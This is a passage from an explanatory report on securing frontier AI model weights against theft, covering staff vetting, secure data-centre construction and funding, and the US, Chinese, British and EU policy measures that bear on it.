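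Nationality is also a poor guide to who will spy. Theodore Hall, who gave the Soviets details of the plutonium bomb, was born in New York, and Klaus Fuchs was a British citizen who had passed British vetting. The Manhattan Project depended heavily on its many foreign-born scientists.

The SL5 draft matches vetting to a person's level of access. People in the lowest tier get basic checks, repeated every 18 months. People in the top tier, who look after the model weights, undergo interviews and close monitoring, repeat the checks every 13 months and accept restrictions after they leave. Most researchers can therefore keep working, and few of them have the access that would make them worth recruiting to steal weights. The system protects ideas less well, because a researcher who understands a new training method can pass it on from memory.

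Private companies can do only part of this vetting. They have no access to intelligence files, and American law generally forbids them from rejecting someone because of national origin unless a federal security requirement applies to the job. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting could ever be good enough for SL5. If not, the government would have to clear the staff itself, which would give officials considerable power over whom a developer employs.

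### Building, refitting and paying

The highest levels of security are difficult to add to a finished data centre. Shielding should be built into the walls, and chip makers need years to add new protections. An analysis by the security company Lava Labs, reported by SecurityWeek, concludes that an ordinary data centre's design can't serve as the blueprint for an AI site. People who want new, purpose-built sites add that building from scratch would let them choose safer suppliers.

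Refitting existing buildings is faster than building a new site. The most capable models are already in those buildings, and one could be stolen before a new site opens. In the meantime, a programme can install better locks, keep fewer copies of the weights and put physical barriers around outdoor equipment. RAND generally recommends completing one security level before spending heavily on the next, but says that a developer in a hurry should start the slowest parts of the higher levels at the same time. A programme can therefore refit existing buildings while it builds a new site, unless the two projects compete for the same money and engineers.

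Who should pay depends partly on who suffers from a theft. A developer loses its investment, while the public may face a hostile state or a terrorist group with a dangerous model. A company that ignores those wider losses will spend too little on security. Liability would give it a reason to spend more, and the law could require insurance. But the damage might far exceed what the company could pay, and nobody may be able to establish who stole what. A company that expected to pay for a theft would also have less reason to report one.

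Public money would pay for protection that no company would buy alone, but taxpayers would then subsidise some of the world's richest companies, which might neglect work they could afford. One possible compromise follows American rules for nuclear power, under which a reactor's owner must guard it against armed intruders but doesn't have to design it to withstand attacks by an enemy state, because defending the country is the government's job. By analogy, developers would pay for something like SL3 and the government would help with the rest. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes security duties that grow stricter as AI becomes more capable, and predicts that companies under the strictest duties will need advice and support from intelligence agencies.

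Proof that states are stealing weights could come too late for developers who wait for it before spending so much on security. Sceptics favour waiting because no case has been publicly confirmed and money spent on shielding can't be spent on chips. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that secure construction added 5 per cent, or $2.5 billion, to the cost of a $50 billion site, and that refitting the site later cost $10 billion. Early spending would then be cheaper on average if the chance of needing the protection was above 25 per cent. This comparison leaves out what a thief might take during the refit, which would strengthen the case for starting early. A developer can also get some of the benefit at low cost by leaving space for shielding and writing security features into chip orders.

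### Who is responsible in the United States

No single American agency is in charge of securing frontier AI. The National Security Agency set up its AI Security Center in 2023 to help defence contractors and the wider industry protect AI systems. The defence act of December 2025 required the center to prepare guidance on theft and sabotage, and required the Pentagon to write cyber and physical security requirements for the AI it buys. A related bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act of 2025, would have required the NSA to describe how the government might build advanced AI in a highly secure facility of its own.

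In June 2026, President Trump gave agencies further tasks in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It directs them to protect frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). *Speed over Caution*, a commentary on the memorandum, reports that the NSA and three other parts of government had 120 days to arrange partnerships with companies to share intelligence, test defences, vet staff and secure data centres. Officials were also to plan high-security computing facilities. The 120 days ended in early October, but the government has published little about the results.

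In Small Wars Journal's interpretation, the memorandum gives the AI Security Center the central role in this work. The center can warn and advise private developers but cannot order them to improve their security. The vetting partnerships could matter most, since they might give companies the help with background checks that the SL5 draft says they may need.

The Justice Department is responsible for prosecuting thieves. On 5 November 2026 it announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche had created by memorandum on 13 October. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend enforcement priorities, write guidance on prosecutions and company safeguards, and act as the department's contact with Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. The task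 force's targets include foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters who misuse AI.

Two of Blanche's deputies, Stanley Woodward and Stephen Weiss, lead the group on his behalf, and the FBI and the department's National Security Division have seats on it. If the group asks, prosecutors must notify it before they bring charges in AI cases. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* notes that they can skip the notice in an emergency. Better coordination might help prosecutors choose charges they can prove, which they failed to do with the espionage counts against Linwei Ding. But a prosecution normally begins after the secrets have been stolen, and a foreign intelligence officer may never stand trial in the United States.

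In April 2026 the White House promised to share intelligence about distillation campaigns with American developers and help them build defences, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reports that NIST has drafted an analysis of threats to AI data centres, with basic recommendations. A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would impose sanctions on foreign companies that copy models through improper queries, according to The Next Web (2026).

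| Measure | Status | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Laws against economic espionage and theft of trade secrets | In force | Everyone |
| Defence act of December 2025 | In force | Federal agencies, and suppliers once the rules enter their contracts |
| NSPM-11 | In force | Federal agencies |
| Justice Department task force | Operating since autumn 2026 | Federal prosecutors |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Large developers |
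| NIST's analysis of AI data centres | Draft | Nobody |
| SL5 standard | Draft | Nobody |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Bill introduced in April 2026 | Nobody, unless Congress passes it |

California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering, but it does not set a minimum level of protection. None of the federal measures requires a private developer to reach a particular level on RAND's scale either, so a company's protection against foreign states still depends mostly on what it chooses to spend.

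### China and Britain

China's government relies more on controlling people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the American government might detain them as bargaining chips. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had handed in their passports. These seem to have been private instructions rather than a published law, so outsiders can't tell how many people they cover.

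Travel limits make it harder for a foreign service to approach a researcher in person, but do little against hackers or a spy who already works in the building. They also cut researchers off from colleagues and could discourage Chinese scientists abroad from coming home.

China also has a broad counter-espionage law, which since July 2023 has covered any documents or data related to national security. Officials can easily stretch that category to include AI research. The government has become wary of American hardware too. In July 2025, regulators summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained backdoors, which Nvidia denied. In November, Reuters reported that new data centres with state funding would have to use Chinese chips. Domestic chips reduce the risk of foreign tampering, but the best of them are slower than Nvidia's, so a Chinese programme that uses them gives up some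 computing power.

Britain relies on criminal law and voluntary standards. Its National Security Act of 2023 created offences of obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison, and of sabotage for a foreign power, punishable by up to life. Many foreign researchers need government clearance before studying or working on sensitive technology at a British university. That rule doesn't cover private AI laboratories, which employ many of the people a spy would target.

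In September 2024 Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a step the United States has not taken. The designation gives their owners more government support in an emergency. The British government published a voluntary code of practice for AI security in January 2025, and in November 2025 it introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which proposed legal security duties for the larger data centres.

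The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act does not specify which attackers that protection must stop, so a company could comply without being ready for a determined state.
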